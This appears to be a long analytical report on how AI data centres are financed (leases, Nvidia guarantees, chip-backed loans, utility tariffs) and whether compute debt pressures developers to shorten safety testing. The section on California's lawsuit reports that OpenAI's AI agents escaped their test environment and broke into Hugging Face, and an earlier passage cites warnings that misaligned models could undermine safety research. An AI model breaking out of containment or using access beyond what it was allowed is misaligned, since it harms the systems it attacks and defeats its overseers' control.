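Bondholders lose money only if the campus sells for very little and Meta either reaches its cap or can't pay. Investors thought this unlikely. The bonds are rated A+, one step below Meta's own, and pay 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt. Meta's own long-dated bonds, sold about two weeks later, paid about 1.1 points more than government debt. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $300 million a year, which Meta will presumably pay through its rent in exchange for a shorter commitment and less debt on its balance sheet.

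The guarantee also takes away much of the flexibility that Meta is paying for, because leaving is cheap only if another company wants the site. Meta would most want to leave if demand for computing collapsed, but the campus would then sell for little and the guarantee would cost Meta a great deal.

If Meta leaves early, it bears the loss first, up to its cap. Blue Owl's funds lose next, then the savers behind the bonds. The deal protects Louisiana's electricity customers less clearly, because the local utility's contract is with a different company.

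### Google and Nvidia as guarantors

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot borrow on Meta's terms. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so its lenders want another company to guarantee its debt (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). They can then base the interest rate on the guarantor's credit.

Google has backed Anthropic's leases in Kentucky in this way. An earlier deal in New York shows more clearly how these guarantees work. In August 2025 TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that had begun building data centres, leased space to the neocloud Fluidstack for ten years for about $6.7 billion. Google promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack owed. In return TeraWulf gave Google the right to buy about 14 percent of the company, so TeraWulf's shareholders paid for the guarantee. They would also bear much of the loss if Fluidstack defaulted, since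 Google covers less than half of the rent.

Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is far larger. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for OpenAI's lease and the construction debt. On 17 August Nvidia signed one capped at $105 billion. Most of the $145 billion reduction comes from covering less of the campus, although Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower than reported*, links it to worries about artificial demand for chips. The larger figure was for the whole site, about 8 gigawatts of computers, and the signed guarantee covers 4.25. A proportional cut would reduce $250 billion to about $133 billion, so only about $28 billion of the reduction reflects easier terms for Nvidia. The company also has an option to back the remaining 3.75 gigawatts, which would add about $93 billion at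 the same rate.

Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares it to a promise about a leased car's value, which doesn't cover the driver's payments. According to *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an essay on Nvidia's blog, the support covers defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a residual value. Lenders therefore have some protection against missed rent too.

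According to Nvidia's August accounts (Nvidia, 2026), its guarantee for each building generally starts when the building's lease starts. Nvidia expects the first of nine phases to be finished in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Until a building opens, SB Energy and its lenders bear the risk of delays and cost overruns without Nvidia's help. After that, Nvidia's exposure on each phase shrinks over the 20-year lease. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Lenders would then rely on OpenAI alone, even if its rating later fell, unless the contract revives the guarantee.

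Nvidia charges no reported fee for the guarantee, but the site will use almost only its equipment. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems there to bring in $150–200 billion. OpenAI would have bought many Nvidia chips anyway, so the guarantee earns Nvidia only the extra sales. If exclusivity raised sales at the site by a tenth, a generation would add $15–20 billion of revenue and, at Nvidia's current 75 percent gross margin, $11–15 billion of profit. The guarantee would then be worth giving if the chance of paying the full $105 billion were below roughly 11 to 14 percent, and later generations would raise that threshold. The guarantee makes the site safer for lenders, but they can't infer from it that Nvidia thinks OpenAI is safe.

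Critics call such deals circular financing, because Nvidia supports customers who then buy its chips. Nvidia replies that OpenAI will pay the lease. Kress, its finance chief, told analysts in August that computing capacity, not demand, was limiting AI developers' growth (Fortune, 2026). The criticism applies more to Nvidia's share purchases than to the Ohio guarantee. When Nvidia buys shares in a developer, the developer can spend that money on Nvidia's chips, whereas a guarantee moves no money unless the tenant defaults. Without the guarantee, though, lenders might not have provided the financing that makes the chip sales possible.

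The larger problem for lenders is that the guarantor would be weakest when the tenant fails and the guarantee is needed, which bankers call wrong-way risk. *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of July 2026. If OpenAI became insolvent because customers wanted less AI, Nvidia would owe money on its Ohio guarantee, lose much of the value of those shares and sell fewer chips in the same year. It could probably still pay, because the cap on the whole guarantee is less than twice its latest quarterly profit of $64.9 billion. *The Bank of Nvidia* (Dayen, 2026) is more pessimistic and argues that one company's control over the industry's finance threatens the wider economy.

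### Nvidia's eleven days without Huang

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, had resigned amid a scandal. Kress ran the company until the board reinstated Huang on 23 November (Dotson 2026, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*).

The Ohio guarantee remained in place through both changes. Midway through the interval, Nvidia reported total guarantees of $118 billion, up $9.5 billion in a quarter, of which Ohio still made up $105 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Kress also said the Ohio guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and computer purchases are under way, which agrees with the August filing.

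New promises were less certain. *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Kress was expected to rein in Nvidia's financing, although Huang had already begun to cut it back. Investors and partners told Nolan they feared that deals would slow. She writes that the most exposed companies are neoclouds whose own customers lack investment-grade credit, since they may be unable to finance chips without a backstop. Nvidia's shares rose about 30 percent on the day Huang returned, which suggests investors thought much depended on him.

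A signed guarantee binds the company that gave it even if its management changes. But a neocloud that has planned next year's expansion around a guarantee it hopes to get has no contract to enforce, and neither does a town or utility that has planned around the neocloud.

Besides its guarantees, Nvidia's August accounts list about $36 billion of promises to rent computing time from AI clouds and $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expects to pass to other companies. Together with the guarantees at that date, these commitments total about $165 billion, close to the $170 billion of credit support that Nolan reports.

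### Loans secured on chips

A neocloud often borrows through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that owns a batch of chips and the contract with the customer who will use them. The customer's payments go to the lenders first. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023 and has since borrowed larger amounts the same way. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and rent them out or sell them, so their loss depends on what used chips are worth then.

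Suppose chips cost 100 and the SPV borrows 80, which it repays in five equal yearly instalments. The table compares the remaining loan with the chips' resale value, assuming two different rates of decline in that value.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' value, falling 20 percent a year | Chips' value, falling 35 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 80 | 65 |
| 2 | 48 | 64 | 42 |
| 3 | 32 | 51 | 27 |
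| 4 | 16 | 41 | 18 |

If the chips lose value slowly, the lenders can recover the full loan of 80 whenever the borrower defaults. A faster decline leaves them short by about 5 if the default comes after two or three years. That loss is small, but it shows why lenders insist on rapid repayment. The lenders would be short by 14 after only twelve months if the chips lost half their value in one bad year.

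The investor Michael Burry and the large cloud companies disagree about which column is right. In November 2025 Burry, who was betting against Nvidia, argued that chips stay useful for two or three years and that the companies were spreading the cost over too long a period. He estimated that this would overstate their profits by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Most of these companies assume five to six years. Earlier in 2025, Amazon had shortened its assumption for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had lengthened its own to five and a half years. CoreWeave, which assumes six years, responded that its 2020 chips were still fully booked and that it had leased out a batch of 2022 chips again at about 95 percent of the original price.

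CoreWeave has evidence for its longer estimate of chip life, but it comes from years when computing was scarce. Chips that can be rented out in a shortage may sit idle in a glut, which is when a neocloud's customers would default. Burry's shorter estimate may be too low, because owners keep old chips running as long as the rent exceeds the power bill, even though newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

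The accounting assumption about how long chips last affects public money if a contract ties compensation to it. After two years, $10 billion of chips would be valued at $6.7 billion on the books if written off evenly over six years, but at $3.3 billion if written off over three. A government that had promised to repay the cost not yet written off, as Spain did for its motorways, would owe twice as much for the same chips under the six-year assumption.

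Nvidia has an unusual influence over lenders' risk. The analyst firm Futurum notes in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* that lenders can price land, building shells and grid connections over 30 years, while chips lose value on a schedule that only Nvidia controls. Nvidia also supports rental income directly. Nolan reports that if CoreWeave has computing time it cannot sell, Nvidia must buy it until the end of 2032, up to a total of $6.3 billion. Under agreements of this kind, Nvidia pays a fixed rate, but the cloud company can withdraw the capacity at any time and sell it to someone else for more. The cloud company therefore keeps the gain if prices rise, while Nvidia takes part of the loss if they fall, which makes banks more willing to lend.

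### The SEC letter on data-centre securitisations

Owners of finished data centres can also raise money by securitisation. An SPV takes ownership of one or more buildings and their leases and sells bonds that it repays from the rent. After the 2008 mortgage crisis, Congress required companies that package loans into bonds to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk, so that they would care whether the loans were sound. It was unclear whether that rule covered data centre bonds, and many issuers had followed it to be safe.

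On 29 July 2026 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, agreed that the rule does not cover bonds backed by data centres. *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026), published by the law firm that requested the guidance, explains that the rule covers bonds backed by "self-liquidating" financial assets, which turn into cash within a finite time by their own terms. A mortgage does this as the borrower repays it, but a data centre produces cash only if its owner keeps letting it or sells it.

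Latham & Watkins, which has an interest in these deals because it has advised on nearly all of them, says sponsors typically keep 30 percent or more of the risk. If a building worth $100 million backs $70 million of bonds, its value can fall by $30 million before bondholders lose anything. The 5 percent rule gave investors much less protection than they already demanded.

Investors may stop requiring sponsors to keep so much of the risk, since such requirements tend to loosen during a boom, and the rule would have set a minimum. If a sponsor issued bonds for 95 against a building worth 100 and the building then lost a quarter of its value, bondholders would lose 20. With bonds for 70, they would lose nothing. The guidance also exempts these deals from a ban on certain conflicts of interest, which stops a bank from packaging bonds and then betting against them, and from a duty to disclose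 outside reviewers' reports before the sale. General laws against fraud still apply. Because sponsors keep so much risk today, the guidance by itself shifts little loss onto anyone. The limit it removes would matter only if lending standards fell, as they did for mortgages before 2008.

### Who holds the debt

Central banks have begun to track AI borrowing, though they can track only part of it. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cites industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. About half of that would come from outside financing, mostly debt. The report warns that as AI companies and credit markets become more closely linked, a fall in share prices could lead to losses on loans.

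Much of the lending comes from private credit funds, which collect money from institutions and lend it directly to companies. According to a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, private credit to AI-related companies totals more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing some years earlier, and could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. The bulletin also found that AI companies paid about the same interest margins as other borrowers, even though share prices implied extraordinary growth and the risks that come with it, so either lenders were charging too little or shareholders were expecting too much.

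Many of these funds invest savers' money. Life insurers and pension funds buy private credit and long-dated bonds like Beignet's because they have to make payments decades ahead. If a life insurer failed, state guaranty funds would cover its policyholders up to a limit. Banks are also exposed, mostly indirectly, because they lend to the funds that lend to the data centres. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025 estimated American and European banks' exposure to investment funds, private lenders and other non-bank firms at about $4.5 trillion, roughly 9 percent of their loans. Only a small part of that is related to AI.

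These figures roughly show who would lose first. They don't show how concentrated the losses would be, because nobody publishes a full list of lenders, and the same exposure can appear twice, at the fund and at the bank that financed it.

### When a utility builds for one customer

A regulated utility recovers the cost of a power plant from its customers over the plant's working life, plus a return for its shareholders. If a large customer leaves or never arrives, the regulator decides who pays the plant's remaining cost. It can stop the utility from recovering costs it judges imprudent, which leaves shareholders with the loss, but it will often judge a plant prudent if the utility built it for a customer who had signed a contract.

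Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on gas plants for a data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years, but the data centre signs a contract for only 15. If the data centre leaves when the contract ends and nobody else needs the power, $1.5 billion is still unrecovered. A million other customers would each owe $1,500, or $100 a year for 15 years, and a return of 8 percent would add another $120 in the first year. If the data centre had never opened and had promised no minimum payment, they would owe twice as much in total. Selling the power elsewhere would reduce the bill in either case.

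Entergy Louisiana, the utility serving Meta's campus, is in a similar position. In August 2025 the state's regulator approved three gas plants, costing about $3.2 billion, largely to serve the site. The power contract runs for 15 years, but gas plants usually last 30 or more. The customer is Laidley, which Beignet now owns. Earthjustice objects that the rent behind the contract comes from a lease Meta can leave every four years, and notes that Beignet was registered on the day the regulator voted. Laidley has few assets of its own, so if Meta left, the protection for Entergy's other customers would depend on the credit support behind the power contract. Meta's published guarantee covers the venture's investors, so in the example above the $12 billion would go to bondholders and Blue Owl, and none to Entergy's customers.

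### South Carolina's unfinished reactors

Utility customers have paid for an unfinished plant before. In 2007 South Carolina's legislature let utilities charge customers for a nuclear plant's financing costs during construction. SCE&G, an investor-owned utility, and the state-owned Santee Cooper then set out to add two reactors at the V.C. Summer site. SCE&G raised its rates nine times to pay for them. By 2017 the project accounted for about 18 percent of a typical household bill, or roughly $27 a month.

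In March 2017 Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was building them, went bankrupt. That July the two utilities abandoned the project after spending about $9 billion, before either reactor had produced any electricity.

The losses fell on Toshiba, SCE&G's shareholders and electricity customers. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent, had guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations and agreed to pay about $2.2 billion, which covered only part of the losses. SCE&G's shareholders lost heavily, and the energy company Dominion bought SCE&G's parent in 2019 after promising customers relief. Even so, Dominion's customers have to pay about $2.3 billion over 20 years for reactors that never ran. Santee Cooper had no shareholders, so its share of the cost fell on its customers and on those of the cooperatives that buy its power. A legal settlement later returned some money to both groups. Prosecutors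 also secured convictions of senior executives for misleading the public about progress.

This case differs from a data centre's gas plant because nuclear overruns are far larger and because the supplier failed, whereas with a data centre the customer is more likely to fail. But the effect of the 2007 law is relevant to both. It moved the risk to electricity customers before the plant was built and let the utilities earn a return on money spent whether or not the project made sense. The legislature repealed the law's main provisions in 2018, too late for this project. Data centres' demand for power has since revived interest in the site, and Santee Cooper has chosen the investor Brookfield to explore finishing the reactors.

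### Minimum payments and their gaps

Several utilities now try to make data centres carry this risk. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a special tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility that is building lines for the Pike County campus. As in a take-or-pay contract, a new data centre above 25 megawatts has to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it asked for, even if it uses less. Its owner also has to show that it can pay, and owes an exit fee if it cancels.

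Requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13 once the tariff required developers to back them with money. The drop supports the suspicion that many requests are speculative, although some of the developers who withdrew may have had real projects and gone to states with easier terms.

Virginia's regulator approved a broader version for Dominion, which also owns power plants there.

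| | AEP Ohio | Dominion in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Length of commitment | Up to 12 years, including four to build up demand | 14 years |
| Minimum payment for lines | 85 percent of contracted demand | 85 percent |
| Minimum payment for power plants | None | 60 percent |
| In force | Since July 2025 | From January 2027 |

Neither tariff covers the whole life of what the utility builds. A line that costs $400 million and lasts 40 years costs $10 million a year if spread evenly, so 12 years of payments at 85 percent would bring in $102 million. If the data centre then left, other customers would have to pay the remaining $298 million unless another large user took its place. That would probably happen for a line near a growing city, but is less likely for one that runs to a remote campus.

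A minimum payment also protects the utility only to the extent that the company owing it can pay. If the customer is an SPV that has lost its tenant, the utility becomes one of its creditors, and the exit fee helps only to the extent that a deposit or a solvent parent backs it. In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantee covers part of the power payments, so the campus's power supplier is better protected than most utilities. Data centres that signed before the tariff took effect keep their older terms.

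AEP Ohio's tariff sets no minimum payment for power plants because the utility owns none. Its customers' electricity comes through PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., which holds auctions to pay plant owners for being available. Forecasts of data-centre demand have pushed auction prices up sharply. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres added about $23 billion to the cost of three successive auctions. Customers across the region pay that, including people hundreds of miles from the nearest data-centre campus. A minimum payment does not reduce this cost, because it arises when data centres open and use power as planned.

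## What is known about financing pressure inside AI companies

Lenders, guarantors and utilities depend on a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic continuing to pay for computing. It is much harder to establish whether those bills affect how carefully a developer tests its models. The direct evidence is filings for investors, companies' own safety rules, press reports that rely on unnamed staff, and a few decisions to hold a model back.

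### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to describe its compute contracts in detail. By its 10 November amendment to the filing, it had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from 30 September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

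Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as they deliver it. About $213.8 billion more in commitments depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing, or can still be cancelled, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*.

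Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has committed to spend on compute. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in June customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion in services not yet delivered. Anthropic tells investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

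Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that an AI developer has to order computing capacity years before it knows what it will earn. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning that it expects to do better about nine times in ten. This is a sensible precaution, but how well it protects the company depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

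The most worrying term is that up to $20 billion of further financing from Google, available until December 2030, depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets for the preceding twelve months. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets and had drawn none of the money by the end of June. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Airlines and other companies tended to be least safe when they were close to a target, but Anthropic seems to be well above Google's targets, so the condition probably puts little pressure on it now. It would matter more in a bad year, when Anthropic would most need the money and delaying a model release could decide whether it qualified.

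Anthropic's models increasingly write its code and carry out its research, including its safety research. The company also warns investors that misaligned models could undermine that work (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would limit what compulsory insurance could do.

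Anthropic's structure gives it some protection from shareholders who want faster releases. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh investors' returns against a stated public purpose, and a trust with no financial stake will elect most of its directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Neither the corporate form nor the trust affects suppliers, who must be paid whatever the directors decide about safety.

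Filings by neoclouds are less useful here. CoreWeave warns investors about debt and reliance on a few large customers, but it does not decide when those customers release their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but he did not give terms like Anthropic's.

### What a three-month pause would cost

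In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). By October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month for much more capacity, with full delivery expected in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one of the two agreements and March 2027 on the other (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

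If Anthropic stopped using these chips for three months in 2027 to investigate a fault in a model, it would still owe $9.3 billion (3 × $3.1 billion), more than half of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Under the May terms, the same pause would have cost $3.75 billion. Ending the contract would save nothing, because the notice period is also three months, and Anthropic would then lose the chips.

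Delaying a release costs Anthropic sales. Counting chip rent as well would overstate the cost, because the rent is due either way and the company could use the chips to serve existing customers or to test the model. Fixed rent does make the loss of sales worse, because the company can't cut its computing bill when its sales fall.

Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. If a delay had cut that quarter's sales by a fifth and computing spending had stayed the same, it would have spent about 73 cents per dollar.

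| Effect of the delay | If computing could fall with sales | If all computing is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Saving on computing | $2.0 billion | 0 |
| Net cost | $1.4 billion | $3.4 billion |

In this example, the fixed contracts more than double the cost of waiting. The real effect is probably smaller, since some computing is flexible and a developer would not want to cut its research in step with sales. Anthropic could easily afford either figure. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion in November.

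The pressure could grow. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. After the first year's $70.7 billion, that leaves an average of about $29 billion a quarter, although some of it is conditional. The bills will be manageable if revenue keeps growing quickly, but if growth stalls, a three-month delay will be much harder to justify to a finance department.

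### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test powerful models and what safeguards they will apply. Several of these frameworks allow a developer to do less if its rivals do less.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made some of the company's measures conditional on other developers adopting similar ones.

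Anthropic reserved a similar right in October 2024. It went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

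These rules are good evidence that competition affects safety decisions, since the companies give it as their reason. They provide little evidence about the effect of debt. A company short of money could still exploit them, because it decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Having an outside body make that judgment would remove the temptation with little downside.

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo says this would trigger extra safety rules. Financing pressure could test those rules, since they would apply in a year when $70.7 billion falls due.

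### How long developers test their models

Most public accounts of shortened testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before the May launch, and that staff were invited to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

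William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to assess models, down from months. Some testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One tester blamed the change on demand for the technology. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month. METR wrote that it had done this testing in a relatively short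 time and with limited information.

OpenAI's answer could be partly right. An automated test can do in an afternoon what took a team a week, and a model that differs little from the last one may need less checking, so the number of days spent testing is a crude measure. It would be more useful to know which tests the developer had planned, which ones it finished before release, and whether any result changed its decision. Developers publish some results, but outsiders rarely see the original plan.

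Accounts of staff feeling rushed at OpenAI come mostly from people who were unhappy enough to speak to a reporter or resign. They establish that some staff felt rushed, but they don't connect the rush to compute contracts. The GPT-4o episode also came before OpenAI had signed most of its large compute contracts.

### Models that developers held back

Large compute bills do not always lead developers to release a finished model that customers want. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general sale. It instead gave access to several dozen organisations so that they could repair important software first.

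Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview shows that large computing commitments do not make restraint impossible. It is weaker evidence that they exert no pressure, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time. In early May it rented the entire capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 chips. A developer whose chips are already busy gives up less revenue by holding back a model than one paying for idle chips.

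In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model, and Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests. It released the model in August. The delay cost OpenAI little revenue because anyone can download and run an open-weight model without paying the company.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack in July in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face. In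 *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office counts at least 80 cyber incidents in all.

In its complaint, the state blames OpenAI's internal culture for the attack. Bonta alleged a commercial motive in his newsletter, writing that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A company without debt could also want growth and speed, so this accusation is not evidence of financing pressure. The state is suing under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, and it can win without proving why OpenAI was careless.

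A trial could still produce better evidence than any filing, because lawyers can demand internal messages. A message linking a testing shortcut to a payment date or funding target would be the first direct proof that financing pressure affected testing. The case also concerns models that OpenAI was still developing. Most of the debate about haste concerns release dates, but a developer in a hurry may skimp on the security of its experiments months before release.

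### Other reasons for haste

Competition, customers and national policy could each produce hurried testing without any help from lenders. They should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fixed compute bills | Testing gets shorter at developers whose bills rise or whose funding targets are near, even when rivals are quiet |
| Competition | Testing gets shorter around rivals' launches, including at developers that owe little |
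| Customer demand | Developers hurry models for sale, but not models that only their own staff will use |
| National policy | Developers in one country change at about the same time, after a government acts |

On present evidence, competition explains more of AI companies' hurry than financing or national policy does. OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in what it described as an experimental release, and published the model's safety documentation only some weeks later. Lenders are unlikely to have forced that timing, because Google funds its AI work largely out of its own profits. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. The US government has added pressure by treating AI as a race with China, but companies were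 hurrying before the policy changed.

Debt and competition can also reinforce each other, as when a developer signs large contracts for fear of falling behind and then needs a successful release to pay for them. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know when testers received each final model, when it launched, and what the developer's payments and funding targets were. They could then check whether releases cluster just before targets, as drug approvals clustered before deadlines.

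Even with that list, a small effect would be hard to detect. An effect of 5 to 12 percent, the range found in other industries, would shorten a three-week test by only one to three days, while the few dozen releases being compared differ in much larger ways.

### How more computing can help safety

Computing commitments also support safety work, since testing models and researching how they behave both require chips. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained that his team had been struggling to get computing. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then to the problem his team worked on, but *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it.

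Safety testing costs a developer little more than electricity when it runs on chips that are already paid for and would otherwise sit idle. In a shortage, the safety team competes with paying customers for chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Testing on those chips was expensive, and a developer with more capacity under long-term contracts would have had less reason to ration it. But spare capacity helps only if managers assign it to testing, and a company under financial pressure may prefer to sell it.

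Rich parent companies and investors also reduce the pressure. Google's AI laboratory doesn't have to cover its rent from its own sales. Anthropic's strong backers are also its suppliers and competitors, and it has warned that they could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX, which trains the rival Grok models, can cancel its contract with Anthropic as easily as Anthropic can. Fear of losing chips to a competitor is a different reason to hurry from fear of not being able to pay rent. Owning or leasing dedicated sites, as Anthropic now plans, would reduce the fear of losing chips but add to the fixed bills.

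### Injuries, fires and emissions at fast-built sites

The Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents is also the subject of the best-known dispute over physical safety. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, opened the site in 2024 after about four months of work. It ran portable gas turbines there without air-pollution permits, and local officials accepted that temporary turbines did not need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents, counted 35 turbines in early 2025. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that turbines are exempt from the permit rules because they are portable.

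The regulators' decisions concern permits and do not establish that anyone fell ill. The city tested the air in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but critics objected that it had not measured ozone. The episode shows how a builder in a hurry may treat a doubtful exemption as permission. xAI seems to have hurried because it started later than OpenAI and Google. Debt is unlikely to have been the main cause, since equity investors paid for much of the early work.

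Fires have a clearer official record, though the most serious recent one was at an older site. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public systems. Police found that workers had been moving backup batteries without cutting all the power. AI campuses also hold many batteries, and their builders are under more pressure to finish, but a maintenance error at a public facility doesn't show how rushing affects fire risk at a private one.

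The figures needed to test for a link between an owner's debt and construction injuries don't exist. US labour statistics group data centre builders with other commercial builders, so nobody can calculate a separate injury rate for AI campuses or compare the rates of indebted owners with those of others. A county or state that grants a campus tax relief could require the owner to publish injuries and hours worked for every contractor on the site.

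## Records of government rescues and the case of AI

If a large AI developer could not pay its computing bills, its landlords, lenders and guarantors would lose money first, and some of them would probably ask a government for help. Lenders charge less today if they expect that help. Economists have measured such expectations in housing finance and banking, where governments eventually paid.

### Measuring a promise that nobody signed

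An implicit guarantee is unwritten, so it doesn't state a maximum as most signed guarantees do. Economists instead estimate its value from interest rates. The yearly value is the firm's debt multiplied by the difference between the interest rate it pays and the higher rate it would pay if nobody expected a rescue.

Suppose a firm owes $100 billion, has a 4 percent chance of defaulting in any year, and would repay half of its debt if it did. Lenders need about 2 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. If they think the state would repay them in full in half of those defaults, even though it has not promised to, they need only 1 point. This saves the firm $1 billion a year.

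Nobody observes the 2 points directly, so economists have to estimate them. They can compare the firm's interest rate with those of similar firms that no government would save, though a larger firm may pay less simply because it is safer or its bonds are easier to sell. They can use credit ratings, since agencies have published ratings of the same bank with and without expected state support. Or they can infer the chance of failure from the firm's share price. Shareholders usually lose nearly everything in a rescue while lenders get their money back, so if the share price implies a high chance of failure and the interest rate doesn't, lenders probably expect help.

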